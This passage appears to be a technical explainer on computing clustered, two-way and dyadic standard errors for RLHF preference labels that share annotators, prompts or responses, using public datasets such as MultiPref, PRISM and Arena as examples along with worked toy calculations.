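# Standard errors for preference data when labels share annotators and prompts

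## Why are preference labels not independent?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A developer generates two responses to a prompt, called a response pair, and asks a person, called an annotator, which one is better. The annotator's choice is a preference label. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that people are asked to compare answers because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. Some annotators are paid contractors, and others are members of the public using a chatbot. Many forms have a scale running from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce the answer to a win for one side before training. A label only compares the two responses with each other, so if both are wrong, the annotator still picks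 the less wrong one.

In the standard pipeline the labels train a reward model, which gives any response a score. The language model then learns to write responses that score highly. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

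Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response the annotator preferred, $y_l$ the other response, and $r$ the score. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 0.4 gives a 60% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training finds the scores that make the collected labels most probable by maximising the average of $\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$ over all labels. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (not Lambert's book of the same title), Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) show that when the score is a weighted sum of response features, this is an ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. If length were the only feature, the reward model would learn one number, the weight on length.

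Each label adds one term to that average, regardless of who gave it. Liu and colleagues point out that the formula implicitly assumes all annotators share one preference mechanism, and they warn that ignoring real differences between people can bias the scores. Precision is a separate problem, because even when the average is the right thing to estimate, a thousand labels may not provide a thousand independent pieces of evidence.

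### Training signals

We use "training signal" below to mean any quantity estimated from preference labels that affects what a reward model learns. Five kinds come up repeatedly.

- The weight on a response feature such as length. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied votes on Compar:IA, a French government site where users compare two anonymous models. One standard deviation of extra length went with 8.3% higher odds of winning, with a 95% interval from 5.7% to 10.6%. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, ran similar regressions on features that software had picked out automatically, holding length constant.
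- A win rate between two models, meaning the share of labels that favour one model's responses over the other's. Developers use it to decide whose responses are worth training on.
- A reward model's accuracy on held-out labels, the share of unseen labels it predicts correctly. *ResponseRank* (2025), for example, trained reward models on one randomly chosen label per response pair in MultiPref, a public dataset with four labels on each pair, and tested them against majority votes. The test pairs are new to the model, but the labels on both sides of the split come from one pool of 227 annotators.
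- The agreement among annotators on a response pair, which a developer can use to down-weight or discard contested pairs. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) classed about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref as contested, and 24% in another dataset, HelpSteer2.
- A contrast between groups of annotators. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, took the 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. On 9.2% of them the experts and the crowdworkers had named opposite winners.

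Standard errors are used to make decisions about a signal, not to train on it. For example, they help people decide whether a preference for longer responses is real enough to correct for, whether one reward model beats another, or whether experts and crowdworkers differ enough to justify paying for experts.

### What a standard error claims

Suppose 400 labels each compare a longer response with a shorter one, and the longer one wins 240 times, or 60%. The usual standard error is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 400}$, about 2.4 percentage points, and adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval from roughly 55% to 65%. The standard error is meant to describe how far a new estimate would typically be from the true value if somebody repeated the whole exercise from scratch, which here is a couple of points.

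*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as random draws from a larger, unseen population of questions. Preference labels involve two such populations, people and prompts. If each of 400 labels came from a new random draw of both, it would be right to divide the variance of the labels by 400 and take the square root to get the standard error. But if eight annotators each label the same 50 response pairs, one pair per prompt, the 400 labels contain only eight draws of a person and 50 draws of a prompt. A standard error computed as if all 400 labels were independent is called a naive standard error.

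Miller found that naive standard errors can be much too small for benchmarks, where several questions often share one reading passage. On three benchmarks, standard errors that allowed for this grouping were 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times the naive ones. These ratios come from models answering test questions, so they don't carry over to people's choices, but they show that the problem can range from negligible to severe.

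### How labels come to move together

The table shows twelve invented labels. Three annotators each judged the same four response pairs, choosing between a long response and a short one in each pair.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | long | long | long | long |
| Ben | short | long | long | short |
| Cleo | long | short | long | short |

The long response wins eight times out of twelve, or 67%. Ana likes long answers and picks them every time. In pair 3, the short response contains a basic factual error, so everybody picks the long one, whatever they think of length.

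If we repeated the study with Ana replaced by someone who likes short answers and picks the long one only in pair 3, the count would drop to five out of twelve, or 42%. It would also drop to five if we kept the original three annotators but replaced pair 3 with a pair in which the long response contains the mistake. Changing a single label moves the result by 8 points, but changing one person or one pair moves it by 25 because three labels flip together. The naive standard error assumes that labels flip independently, so it doesn't account for these larger shifts.

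The dependence between labels also varies with what is being estimated, so no single amount of dependence describes a whole dataset. Suppose we want to estimate how often annotators choose the response on the left, and the form shuffles the sides at random. Ana's preference for length would then make her equally likely to choose either side, independently in each comparison, so her four labels would be as informative for this estimate as labels from four people.

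### Ten labels from one person

If half of all annotators pick the longer response 80% of the time and the other half pick it 40% of the time, the longer response wins 60% of the time across all annotators, which is the number a developer wants to know.

Ten labels from ten randomly chosen people estimate the target rate with a standard error of about 15 points. Ten labels from one randomly chosen person have a standard error of about 24 points, because they estimate that person's own rate, which is 20 points away from the target. Random variation in the person's individual choices adds further error.

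The gap widens with more labels. The standard error is 1.5 points for a thousand labels from a thousand people, but 20 points for a thousand labels from one person. For that one person's labels, the naive formula would typically give 1.3 or 1.5 points, depending on which half the person came from. In this example, an unlimited number of labels from one annotator gives the same standard error as six labels from six people.

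The one person's thousand labels are still useful data. A developer building an assistant for that person alone could use all of them, and the naive standard error would be about right. It becomes misleading when the conclusion is meant to cover people the study never asked.

This dependence also gives no reason to expect the estimate itself to be too high or too low. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider correlation that extends across annotators who work for the same vendor under the same conditions. In their model, correlation leaves the average preference unchanged and reduces only the effective number of independent observations. In one illustration, 1,000 annotators are equivalent to about 48 independent ones. They chose the correlation for that example and note that nobody has directly measured it among RLHF annotators.

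### Is Ana realistic?

Annotators do seem to differ in this way. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analysed about 115,000 votes from Arena, a public site where users compare two anonymous models. For the average user, a response one standard deviation longer wins 60% of the time. The estimated spread in tastes implies a win rate of about 67% for a user whose preference for length is one standard deviation above average, and about 52% for a user one standard deviation below. About 9% of users prefer shorter responses.

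This is limited evidence about shared annotators because Fradkin and colleagues treated all votes as independent and never linked the votes of one user. Part of the spread may come from the same person wanting different things on different days, which wouldn't make that person's labels correlated. Movva and colleagues provide better evidence because one of their datasets, Community Alignment, identifies its annotators. They let each annotator have a separate weight on each feature. Annotators disagreed most about paragraphs versus bulleted lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% leaned towards paragraphs. Learning an annotator's own weight from up to 16 conversations also improved predictions for that annotator's other conversations, so the preference persists. The improvement was small, at most about 1.1% on AUC, a standard measure of predictive accuracy.

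Labels on the same response pair can be correlated because one response is plainly better. In the Arena data, a response that an automated judge scored 7 out of 10 for accuracy beats an otherwise identical one scored 3 about 73% of the time. If several people labelled such a pair, most of their labels would agree, though Arena collects only one vote per prompt. Many pairs have no such obvious winner. Jha found that the two experts who labelled the same MultiPref pair disagreed 50.1% of the time.

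### More certain, or less?

Published papers differ in how they handle shared annotators. *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video-generating models, ranks six models from 2,696 votes by seven annotators. It computes its intervals by resampling votes, which simulates the same seven people voting again. *JudgmentBench* (2026) has 300 judgements from 12 annotators and resamples the annotators, which simulates finding 12 new people. Fradkin and colleagues call their standard errors approximate, partly because some votes share a voter. Zilinskas and colleagues say their intervals cannot account for repeated users, since the public data carry no user identifier.

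Dependence among labels is more likely to change a conclusion when the estimate is only a few standard errors from zero. In the formatting analysis by Zilinskas and colleagues, bold text was associated with 19.0% higher odds of winning and emoji with 3.5%, and both intervals excluded zero. The standard error for bold text would have to be more than six times as large for its interval to reach zero, but the one for emoji would have to be only a little less than twice as large. The public release has no user identifiers, so nobody can use it to work out whether the emoji interval would still exclude zero after accounting for labels from the same user.

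Treating labels as independent can also make the standard error of a difference too large. Miller shows that when two models answer the same benchmark questions, comparing them question by question gives a smaller standard error than treating their scores as unrelated, because a hard question lowers both models' scores and this shared effect cancels in the difference. The same can happen when experts and crowdworkers label the same response pairs. A plainly better response shifts both groups' labels in its favor, and this shared shift cancels when one group's result is subtracted from the other's.

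For any training signal, we need to find out whether ignoring shared annotators and prompts makes it look more or less certain than it is, and whether correcting this would change anyone's conclusion about it.

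## Which labels share an annotator or a prompt in real datasets?

An analyst has to know which labels share annotators and prompts to correct a standard error for them. In some public datasets, several annotators judge the same prompts, as Ana, Ben and Cleo did in the invented example. Statisticians call this layout crossed. In others, each annotator writes their own prompts and judges only the answers to those, so every prompt belongs to one annotator. This layout is called nested. Some developers publish labels without any record of who gave them, which rules out most corrections for annotators whatever the layout.

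The table sorts nine datasets by layout. A PRISM label is a score for a single response, a Community Alignment label is a choice of one response out of four, and the other labels compare two responses. The figures per annotator are the number of labels divided by the number of annotators, except the median for Community Alignment. A dash marks an unknown figure.

| Dataset | Layout | Labels | Annotators | Prompts | Labels per annotator | Labels per response pair | Annotator identifiers released? |
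|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | crossed | 41,844 | 227 | 5,323 | 184 | 4 | yes |
| MT-Bench | crossed | 3,355 | – | 80 | – | varies | yes |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | crossed | 121,428 | over 6,400 | up to 40,476 | about 19 | 3 | – |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | crossed | 27,375 | – | up to 9,125 | – | 3 | no |
| Community Alignment | mixed | 233,319 | 3,603 | 2,582 with ten or more annotators, plus others | 67 (median) | one choice per set of four, or ten and more on shared sets | yes |
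| PRISM | nested | 68,371 | 1,396 | 27,172 | 49 | one score per response | yes |
| Arena (one sample) | nested | about 115,000 | – | nearly one per label | – | 1 | – |
| HUMAINE | nested | 119,890 | 23,404 | about 24,000 conversations | 5 | 5, one per question | apparently not |
| HH-RLHF | nested | 169,352 | 115 | – | 1,473 | 1 | no |

### Several people on the same prompts

MultiPref has 10,461 response pairs built from 5,323 prompts, or about two pairs per prompt. Each pair has four labels. A typical label shares its annotator with about 183 other labels and its prompt with about seven, three of which are on the same response pair. If workloads are uneven, the number sharing an annotator is higher, because most labels then come from the busiest annotators.

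The number of labels that share an annotator or a prompt matters as much as how strongly those labels are correlated. In MultiPref, one annotator's slight taste for long answers shifts about 184 labels together, while a plainly better response to one prompt shifts only four. For an estimate like the weight on length, we therefore expect shared annotators to matter more than shared prompts, unless labels on the same prompt are far more alike than labels from the same person.

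With crossed data, an analyst can check whether sharing an annotator or a response pair makes labels match more often. For example, the labels can be compared on whether they favor the longer response. If two labels from one person on unrelated prompts match more often than two labels from different people on unrelated prompts, the difference comes from the annotator. If two people's labels match more often on the same response pair than on unrelated pairs, the difference comes from the pair. Ana, Ben and Cleo judged every response pair, but the average MultiPref annotator saw less than 2% of the pairs in that dataset, and two annotators picked at random have only about 2.4 pairs in common. The comparison still works because it can pool all the cases where two people labeled the same response pair, and MultiPref has more than 60,000 of those.

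MT-Bench has only 80 questions, each answered by six models. It has 3,355 human votes, or about 42 per question. Jha notes that the dataset marks which annotators are the benchmark's authors and which are recruited experts.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey with an even more lopsided design. The researchers recruited 15,000 people in five countries and showed each of them 20 prompts, drawn at random from a list of 60 that the researchers had picked by hand. That yields about 300,000 choices, or 5,000 per prompt, but only 60 prompts.

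### Everyone writes their own prompts

By contrast, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, surveyed 1,500 people and then asked them to talk to language models about subjects they chose. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the top-scoring model, which gave two answers per turn for the participant to score. No two participants judged the same response.

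PRISM can show that a participant's scores favour long answers across conversations, but not whether she likes length or asked questions that need long answers, because no one else rated answers to the same prompts. This is a realistic worry, since Kirk and colleagues found that some topics were more common among some demographic groups than others.

Nesting makes the standard error easier to compute. Each prompt belongs to one participant, so an analyst who groups labels by participant has also grouped them by prompt and has no second kind of overlap to handle. Kirk and colleagues grouped by participant when they regressed conversation topics on participants' backgrounds. Analysts can do this with PRISM because its release links each rating to a pseudonymous identifier.

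Comparing only responses to the same prompt doesn't remove the need to group labels by participant. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 opening-turn responses rated by 1,396 PRISM participants. They measured each response's features relative to the other responses in its conversation, which holds the participant and the prompt constant. A participant's tendency to give everything high scores then doesn't affect the estimated weight on length, but a consistent preference for longer responses still does, and it can affect the ratings in all of that participant's roughly six conversations.

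Participant identifiers don't capture two other kinds of overlap. First, different people can ask nearly the same question. Kirk and colleagues sorted 70% of the opening prompts into 22 topics, so two strangers' questions about the same controversy may produce related labels. Second, the same people can appear in another dataset. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the participants two years later and collected more than 67,000 further judgements from them. Anyone who pools the two datasets should treat a returning participant's labels from both as one group.

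Arena is nested too, since voters type their own prompts. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, looked at pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes. In over 99.9% of cases, a prompt had only one vote for a given pair, and no prompt had more than two. Grouping by prompt therefore changes almost nothing when the signal is a win rate between two models. Lee concludes that correlation between judgements is negligible in these data, but the evidence only covers correlation within prompts. Lee didn't group votes by voter, so we don't know from this check whether a few enthusiasts cast many of them. The check also doesn't cover prompts that many people tried on different pairs of models, which could matter for a signal that pools all the models, such as the weight on length.

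### A mixture of both

Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues released alongside their survey, combines the two layouts. Its labels come from 3,603 annotators, who are separate from the survey's 15,000 respondents, so grouping the labels by annotator gives 3,603 groups. Annotators held conversations of two to four turns. The first prompt came from a prepared list or from the annotator, and the annotator wrote every later prompt.

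At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. These shared prompts account for at least 25,820 choices, about 11% of the dataset. Shared first prompts can't account for more than half of the dataset, because every conversation includes at least one later turn. An analyst can use the shared prompts to estimate how much of the variation comes from people and how much from prompts. Those estimates may not fit the annotators' own prompts, because people probably choose subjects they have firmer opinions about.

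Annotators overlap on prompts in Community Alignment, MultiPref and MT-Bench. Zhang and colleagues describe Community Alignment as the first preference dataset with this overlap, but MultiPref and MT-Bench had it earlier, with far fewer annotators than Community Alignment's 3,603.

### No record of who labelled what

HH-RLHF, an early dataset from the AI company Anthropic, has the most comparisons per annotator of any dataset in the table. Zhang and colleagues count 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators, about eight times as many per person as in MultiPref. If annotators' tastes differ at all, the naive standard error should be least accurate for this dataset. But the public files don't link labels to annotators, so no statistical method can group the labels by person. The same is true of the Compar:IA votes discussed earlier.

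NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets have several annotators on each response pair. Jha found no annotator identity in HelpSteer2, only scores averaged over annotators. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five labels per pair from more than 6,400 people for its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They then kept the three labels that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. This filtering may well produce better training data, but it distorts any estimate of dependence. The remaining labels on a pair agree more than those of three randomly chosen people would, so using them would overestimate how much the response pair matters.

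HelpSteer3's annotators are also grouped by vendor. Scale AI supplied the annotators for general, science and coding prompts, and Translated supplied those for prompts in other languages. Scale AI's annotators more often said that one response was clearly better, while Translated's more often gave hedged verdicts. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained their annotators differently, but also that the multilingual prompts may have been easier to answer well. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk modelled this kind of vendor-wide correlation, but it can't be measured in HelpSteer3 because the two vendors worked on different material.

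Missing annotator identifiers do less harm when hardly anyone labels more than once. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a comparison of 28 models. Each participant talked to two models at once about a topic of their choice, then compared them on five questions, such as which one communicated better. If every conversation produced five judgements, the 119,890 judgements come from 23,978 conversations. There were 23,404 participants, so repeat visits must have been rare, even though the rules allowed them. An analysis of one question would therefore have almost as many people as labels, and shared annotators should have little effect on the accuracy of its naive standard error, but pooling all five questions would include five labels from nearly everyone.

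Later releases may make it harder to group votes by annotator. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) describes a version of HUMAINE with 174,000 votes. It lists the fields attached to each vote as the two models, the winner, and the annotator's age, country, ethnicity and politics, but no participant identifier. Petrova and colleagues rely on their statistical model to deal with people who took part more than once, but that model has terms only for demographic groups, not for individuals. An analyst could group votes by demographic profile as a crude substitute, since one person's votes should all carry the same profile, but each group could contain many different people.

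### One response in several pairs

Labels can also share a response. If an annotator ranks $K$ responses to a prompt, a developer can turn the ranking into $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, each with a winner and a loser. Four responses give six pairs, and nine give 36. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes it as common practice to label either one pair or all possible pairs for each prompt.

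The pairs from one ranking are much less informative than the same number of separate judgements. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs, but the eight comparisons between neighbours in the ranking determine the other 28. One misjudged response also affects every pair that contains it. If an annotator overlooks an error in response A, A may wrongly rank above B, C and D.

We can work out the size of the problem in a simple case. Suppose the responses are equally good and the annotator ranks them at random. Knowing that A beat B raises the chance that A also beat C from 1/2 to 2/3, because A is ahead of C in two of the three orders that put A ahead of B (ABC, ACB and CAB). The correlation between the two results is therefore 1/3. Now suppose an analyst estimates the weight on a feature such as length from all the pairs in many such rankings. Adding up the correlations between pairs that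 share a response gives

$$\frac{\text{correct variance}}{\text{naive variance}} = 1 + \frac{K-2}{3} = \frac{K+1}{3}.$$

With two responses, the ratio is 1, so the naive standard error is correct. With four, the ratio is 5/3 and the correct standard error is 29% larger than the naive one. With nine, the ratio is 10/3 and the correct standard error is 83% larger. These increases come from response reuse alone and don't include the effect of lasting differences between annotators.

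A single choice among several responses has a similar effect. When a Community Alignment annotator picks one response out of four, the choice implies three pairs, all with the same winner. The same kind of calculation gives a variance ratio of $K/2$, so treating the three pairs as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of about 1.4. Converting each set of PRISM scores into all its possible pairs would produce roughly 61,000 pairs, most from opening turns in which each response appears in two or three pairs.

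The best-known case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained with labels from about 40 contractors (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, so the reward model's 33,000 training prompts produced roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs. When the team first shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. Each response could appear in up to eight pairs, so one pass could train on it up to eight times.

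They processed all the pairs from a prompt together and divided the loss by the number of pairs, so a ranking of nine responses had the same total weight as a ranking of four, instead of six times as much. Training took less computation because the model read each response only once, and accuracy on validation data improved. But this changes how the model learns from the pairs and doesn't provide a standard error. Anyone who estimated a training signal from the same pairs would still need to treat each ranking as one group. Grouping by annotator or by prompt keeps a ranking's pairs together, since they share both.

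Response reuse also affects how to split data for testing. If one pair from a ranking is in the training set and another is in the test set, the reward model has been trained on one of the test responses and on the same annotator's opinion of it. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) avoided this in Community Alignment by keeping each conversation turn entirely on one side of the split.

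Ouyang and colleagues kept each customer's prompts on one side of the split between training and test data. In a separate experiment, they divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on labels from four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors whose labels they were trained on, and 69.6% of the choices made by the other contractors. A test that shared annotators with the training data would therefore have overstated accuracy for new annotators by about three percentage points.

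## How are two-way and dyadic standard errors computed?

Once an analyst knows which labels share an annotator or a prompt, the correction takes little more than addition. Suppose $N$ labels record whether the longer response won, with $y_i = 1$ if it did and $y_i = 0$ if it didn't. The win rate of the longer response is the sum of the labels divided by $N$, and the variance of a sum is the sum of all the covariances among its parts:

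$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_i y_i\Big) = \sum_i \sum_j \mathrm{Cov}(y_i, y_j)$$

Twelve labels give 144 terms. Twelve of these pair a label with itself and are ordinary variances. The other 132 are covariances between different labels, which the naive standard error sets to zero.

We don't know the true covariances, but we can estimate them from residuals. A label's residual, $e_i$, is the label minus its predicted value, which here is the overall win rate. If two labels tend to be high or low together, their residuals tend to have the same sign, so the product $e_i e_j$ tends to be positive. A single product is a very noisy estimate of one covariance, but the sum of thousands of products can be a good estimate of the sum of the covariances.

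Using the products of all pairs would give an estimated variance of zero for any dataset, because those products add up to the square of the sum of the residuals, and residuals around a mean sum to zero. Clustering avoids this by assuming that labels with no member in common are uncorrelated and dropping their products. It makes no assumption about the strength or direction of the correlation between labels that share a member.

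### Twelve labels by hand

In the table below, three annotators judge the same four prompts, with one response pair per prompt. A 1 means the longer response won. It won six of the twelve judgments, so the win rate is 50% and every residual is +0.5 or −0.5.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Sum of residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +2 |
| Eli | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
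| Fay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Sum of residuals | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The naive standard error uses only the twelve squares, which are each 0.25 and add up to 3. The win rate is the sum of the labels divided by 12, so its variance is 3/144 and its standard error is √(3/144) ≈ 0.144.

To cluster by annotator, we also keep the products of different labels from the same person. Each person's 16 products add up to the square of that person's summed residuals. The total is $2^2 + 0^2 + (-2)^2 = 8$, and the standard error is $\sqrt{8/144}$, or 0.236. Clustering by prompt works the same way on the columns. The total is $4 \times 0.5^2 = 1$, and the standard error is 0.083.

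Two-way clustering keeps a product if the labels share an annotator or a prompt. Adding the two totals, 8 and 1, counts the twelve squares twice, because every label shares both its annotator and its prompt with itself. We subtract the sum of the squares, 3, once and get $8 + 1 - 3 = 6$.

| Products kept | Total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Squares only (naive) | 3 | 0.144 |
| Same annotator | 8 | 0.236 |
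| Same prompt | 1 | 0.083 |
| Same annotator or same prompt (two-way) | 6 | 0.204 |

Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2011), in *Robust Inference With Multiway Clustering*, give the general rule, which two other groups worked out independently:

$$V_{\text{two-way}} = V_{\text{annotator}} + V_{\text{prompt}} - V_{\text{both}}$$

Ordinary software for one-way clustering can compute each $V$. For $V_{\text{both}}$, each cluster is the set of labels that share both an annotator and a prompt. In the example, each cluster holds one label, so $V_{\text{both}}$ is the naive variance. It is larger than the naive variance when labels within a cluster are positively correlated. MultiPref has about two response pairs per prompt. If one annotator labels both pairs, the product of those two labels is in both the annotator total and the prompt total, so subtracting only the squares would still count it twice.

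Some analysts leave out the subtraction because $V_{\text{both}}$ can become negligible when there are many large clusters of both kinds. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2024), in *Jackknife Inference with Two-Way Clustering*, advise against relying on this. If the labels are independent, all three terms estimate the same variance, so leaving out the subtraction doubles the variance estimate and makes the standard error 41% too large. Prompts in preference datasets often have only a few labels each, so $V_{\text{both}}$ is unlikely to be negligible compared with the prompt term.

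In the 2008 working version of *Robust Inference with Multi-way Clustering*, Cameron, Gelbach and Miller tested the method on the earnings of about 1.4 million American women. They assigned an invented law to some states and years at random, so its true effect was zero and a 5% significance test should have found an effect only 5% of the time. The test found one 93% of the time with standard errors that ignored clustering, more than 17% of the time with one-way clustering, and 8.9% of the time with two-way clustering. Two-way clustering came much closer to 5% than the others, but its standard errors were still somewhat too small.

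The estimate is reliable only if the method drops most of the products. In the twelve-label example, it keeps 72 of 144, which is far too many. In MultiPref, a typical label shares an annotator or a prompt with about 190 of the 41,844 labels, so two-way clustering keeps only about 0.5% of the products.

### Why two-way can fall below one-way

In the example, the two-way standard error (0.204) is smaller than the one clustered by annotator (0.236), even though two-way clustering allows for more kinds of dependence. The two-way variance is the annotator variance plus $V_{\text{prompt}} - V_{\text{both}}$, which contains the products of different annotators' labels on the same prompt. These products can be negative, and here they add up to $1 - 3 = -2$. On each prompt, two annotators agree with each other and the third disagrees with both, so there are more negative products than positive ones.

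Two different annotators' labels match in 4 of 12 cases on the same prompt and in 12 of 36 cases on different prompts. Both rates are one third, so there is no evidence here that sharing a prompt makes annotators less likely to agree.

The −2 arises because the residuals are measured against the average of these three annotators. All the products add up to zero and those within annotators add up to 8, so those between different annotators must add up to −8. A quarter of the products between different annotators involve a shared prompt, and these add up to −2, a quarter of −8, as we would expect if prompts had no effect. This artefact is tiny with hundreds of annotators, but with three it noticeably lowers the standard error.

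As a safeguard, MacKinnon and colleagues propose using the largest of three standard errors, which in our setting are clustered by annotator, by prompt and two-way. That gives 0.236 here, which seems the more sensible figure because the labels show no prompt effect that could justify a smaller one.

The two-way variance can be negative. Suppose two annotators judge the same two prompts, and one chooses the longer response only on prompt 1 while the other chooses it only on prompt 2. The residuals sum to zero for each annotator and for each prompt, so the two-way total is $0 + 0 - 1 = -1$ and the standard error is undefined. Cameron and colleagues suggest using the larger of the two one-way standard errors in such cases. They found that negative variances were infrequent and occurred mostly in data with very few clusters and no need for clustering in more than one dimension.

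Taking the largest standard error can overstate the uncertainty, because products on the same prompt sometimes should be negative. For example, they can be negative for the difference between experts' and crowdworkers' win rates on the same response pairs, because the effect of a plainly better response cancels out. A two-way standard error below the annotator one is then correct. Working out first what sign the prompt products should have therefore helps in choosing a rule.

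Software usually multiplies each variance by a small-sample factor, which for the annotator variance is $G/(G-1)$, where $G$ is the number of annotators. In the example, these factors raise the annotator standard error from 0.236 to 0.289 and the two-way standard error from 0.204 to 0.264, but even the corrected figures are rough because there are only three annotators.

### The weight on a feature

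The same method gives a standard error for the weight on length in a Bradley-Terry regression, the formula that links reward model scores to labels. Let $x_i$ be the length of the first response minus the length of the second, let $y_i$ be 1 if the annotator chose the first response, and let $\beta$ be the weight. The predicted probability of choosing the first response is $p_i = \sigma(\beta x_i)$, and each label contributes

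$$s_i = (y_i - p_i)\,x_i$$

to the equation that determines the weight. The fitted weight, $\hat\beta$, is the one at which these contributions add up to zero. At the true weight, they would add up to some other number, $S$, because of chance. Raising the weight lowers the sum at a rate of $A = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)x_i^2$, so the fitted weight differs from the true one by about $S/A$. The variance of the estimate is therefore the variance of $S$ divided by $A^2$. Since $S$ is a sum over labels, we can estimate its variance as before, with contributions in place of residuals:

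$$\hat V(\hat\beta) = \frac{1}{A}\; B\; \frac{1}{A}, \qquad B = \sum_{\substack{i,\,j\text{ share}\\ \text{a member}}} s_i s_j$$

Statisticians call this a sandwich estimator because $B$ sits between two copies of $1/A$. With several features, $x_i$ becomes a list of differences and $A$ and $B$ become matrices, but the rule for keeping or dropping products stays the same. Cameron and colleagues extend two-way clustering in this way to logistic regression, which includes Bradley-Terry regression as a special case.

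We can check this against the twelve labels. If the longer response is exactly one unit longer in every pair and we list it first, the fitted weight is zero, every predicted probability is 0.5, and the contributions equal the earlier residuals. $A$ is $12 \times 0.25 = 3$. The two-way standard error of the weight is $\sqrt{6}/3$, or 0.82 on the log-odds scale, and the naive one is $\sqrt{3}/3$, or 0.58. Their ratio is 1.41, the same as for the win rate.

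The ratio usually differs from one feature to another, because the feature difference affects every product. A pair in which both responses have the same amount of bold text contributes nothing to the weight on bold text, however strongly annotators agree about the pair. The order in which we list two responses doesn't matter for the weight on length, because swapping them reverses the signs of both the residual and the length difference, so the contribution stays the same.

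*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of sandwich to rank language models from AI judges' verdicts. It adds up the contributions within each prompt, because judgements of one prompt share its difficulty and may concern the same responses. In the paper's simulations, five judges evaluated the same response pair for each prompt. With clustering by prompt, the 95% intervals contained the true win probability 94.4–95.2% of the time, compared with only 82.8–84.1% when the judgements were treated as independent.

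In these simulations, when the model left out the judges' biases, such as a preference for whichever response came first, the clustered intervals contained the true value 55.3% of the time in the smallest samples and 36.3% in the largest. A clustered standard error measures how much an estimate would vary, but doesn't correct an estimate centred on the wrong value. More data then makes coverage worse because the intervals shrink around that value.

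*OSCAR* clusters by prompt alone because it treats the judges as fixed. Its intervals describe how results would vary if the same AI judges saw new prompts, which is reasonable for software that a developer can run again. When human annotators stand in for a wider population, the intervals also need to allow for a new draw of annotators.

### Pairs drawn from one population

In some data, both members of a pair come from the same population, such as two countries that trade with each other. Cameron and Miller (2023), in *Robust Inference for Dyadic Data with Application to the Gravity Model*, point out that the error in predicting trade between the US and the UK may be correlated with the error for any other pair that includes either country. Dyadic clustering allows for all these correlations.

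*The Formation of Risk Sharing Networks* (Fafchamps and Gubert, 2006) introduced the dyadic estimator in a study of which households in the rural Philippines could rely on each other for help. For two pairs $(i, j)$ and $(k, l)$, the estimator includes the product of the residuals if $i = k$, $j = l$, $i = l$ or $j = k$. Two-way clustering on the first and second members covers only $i = k$ and $j = l$, so it misses cases in which a member is first in one pair and second in another.

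Suppose four labels, from four annotators on four prompts, compare model A with B, B with C, C with D, and D with E. The longer response wins the first two comparisons and loses the other two, so the residuals are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. No model is listed first twice or second twice, so two-way clustering on the two positions sums only the four squared residuals, and the standard error is the naive 0.25. But B, C and D each appear in two comparisons. Dyadic clustering adds the products of the residuals for labels that share a model, which are 0.25, −0.25 and 0.25, and counts each twice because the double sum includes both orders. This raises the total from 1 to 1.5 and the standard error to 0.31.

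A quicker way to get the same total is to add up the residuals of all labels that involve each model, then square each model's sum. The squares are 0.25, 1, 0, 1 and 0.25, which add up to 2.5. Each label involves two models, so this total includes its squared residual twice. Subtracting the four squared residuals once leaves 1.5.

Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2015), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, write the calculation in terms of variances that standard software can produce. With $M$ members,

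$$V_{\text{dyadic}} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} V_m - V_{\text{pair}} - (M-2)\,V_0$$

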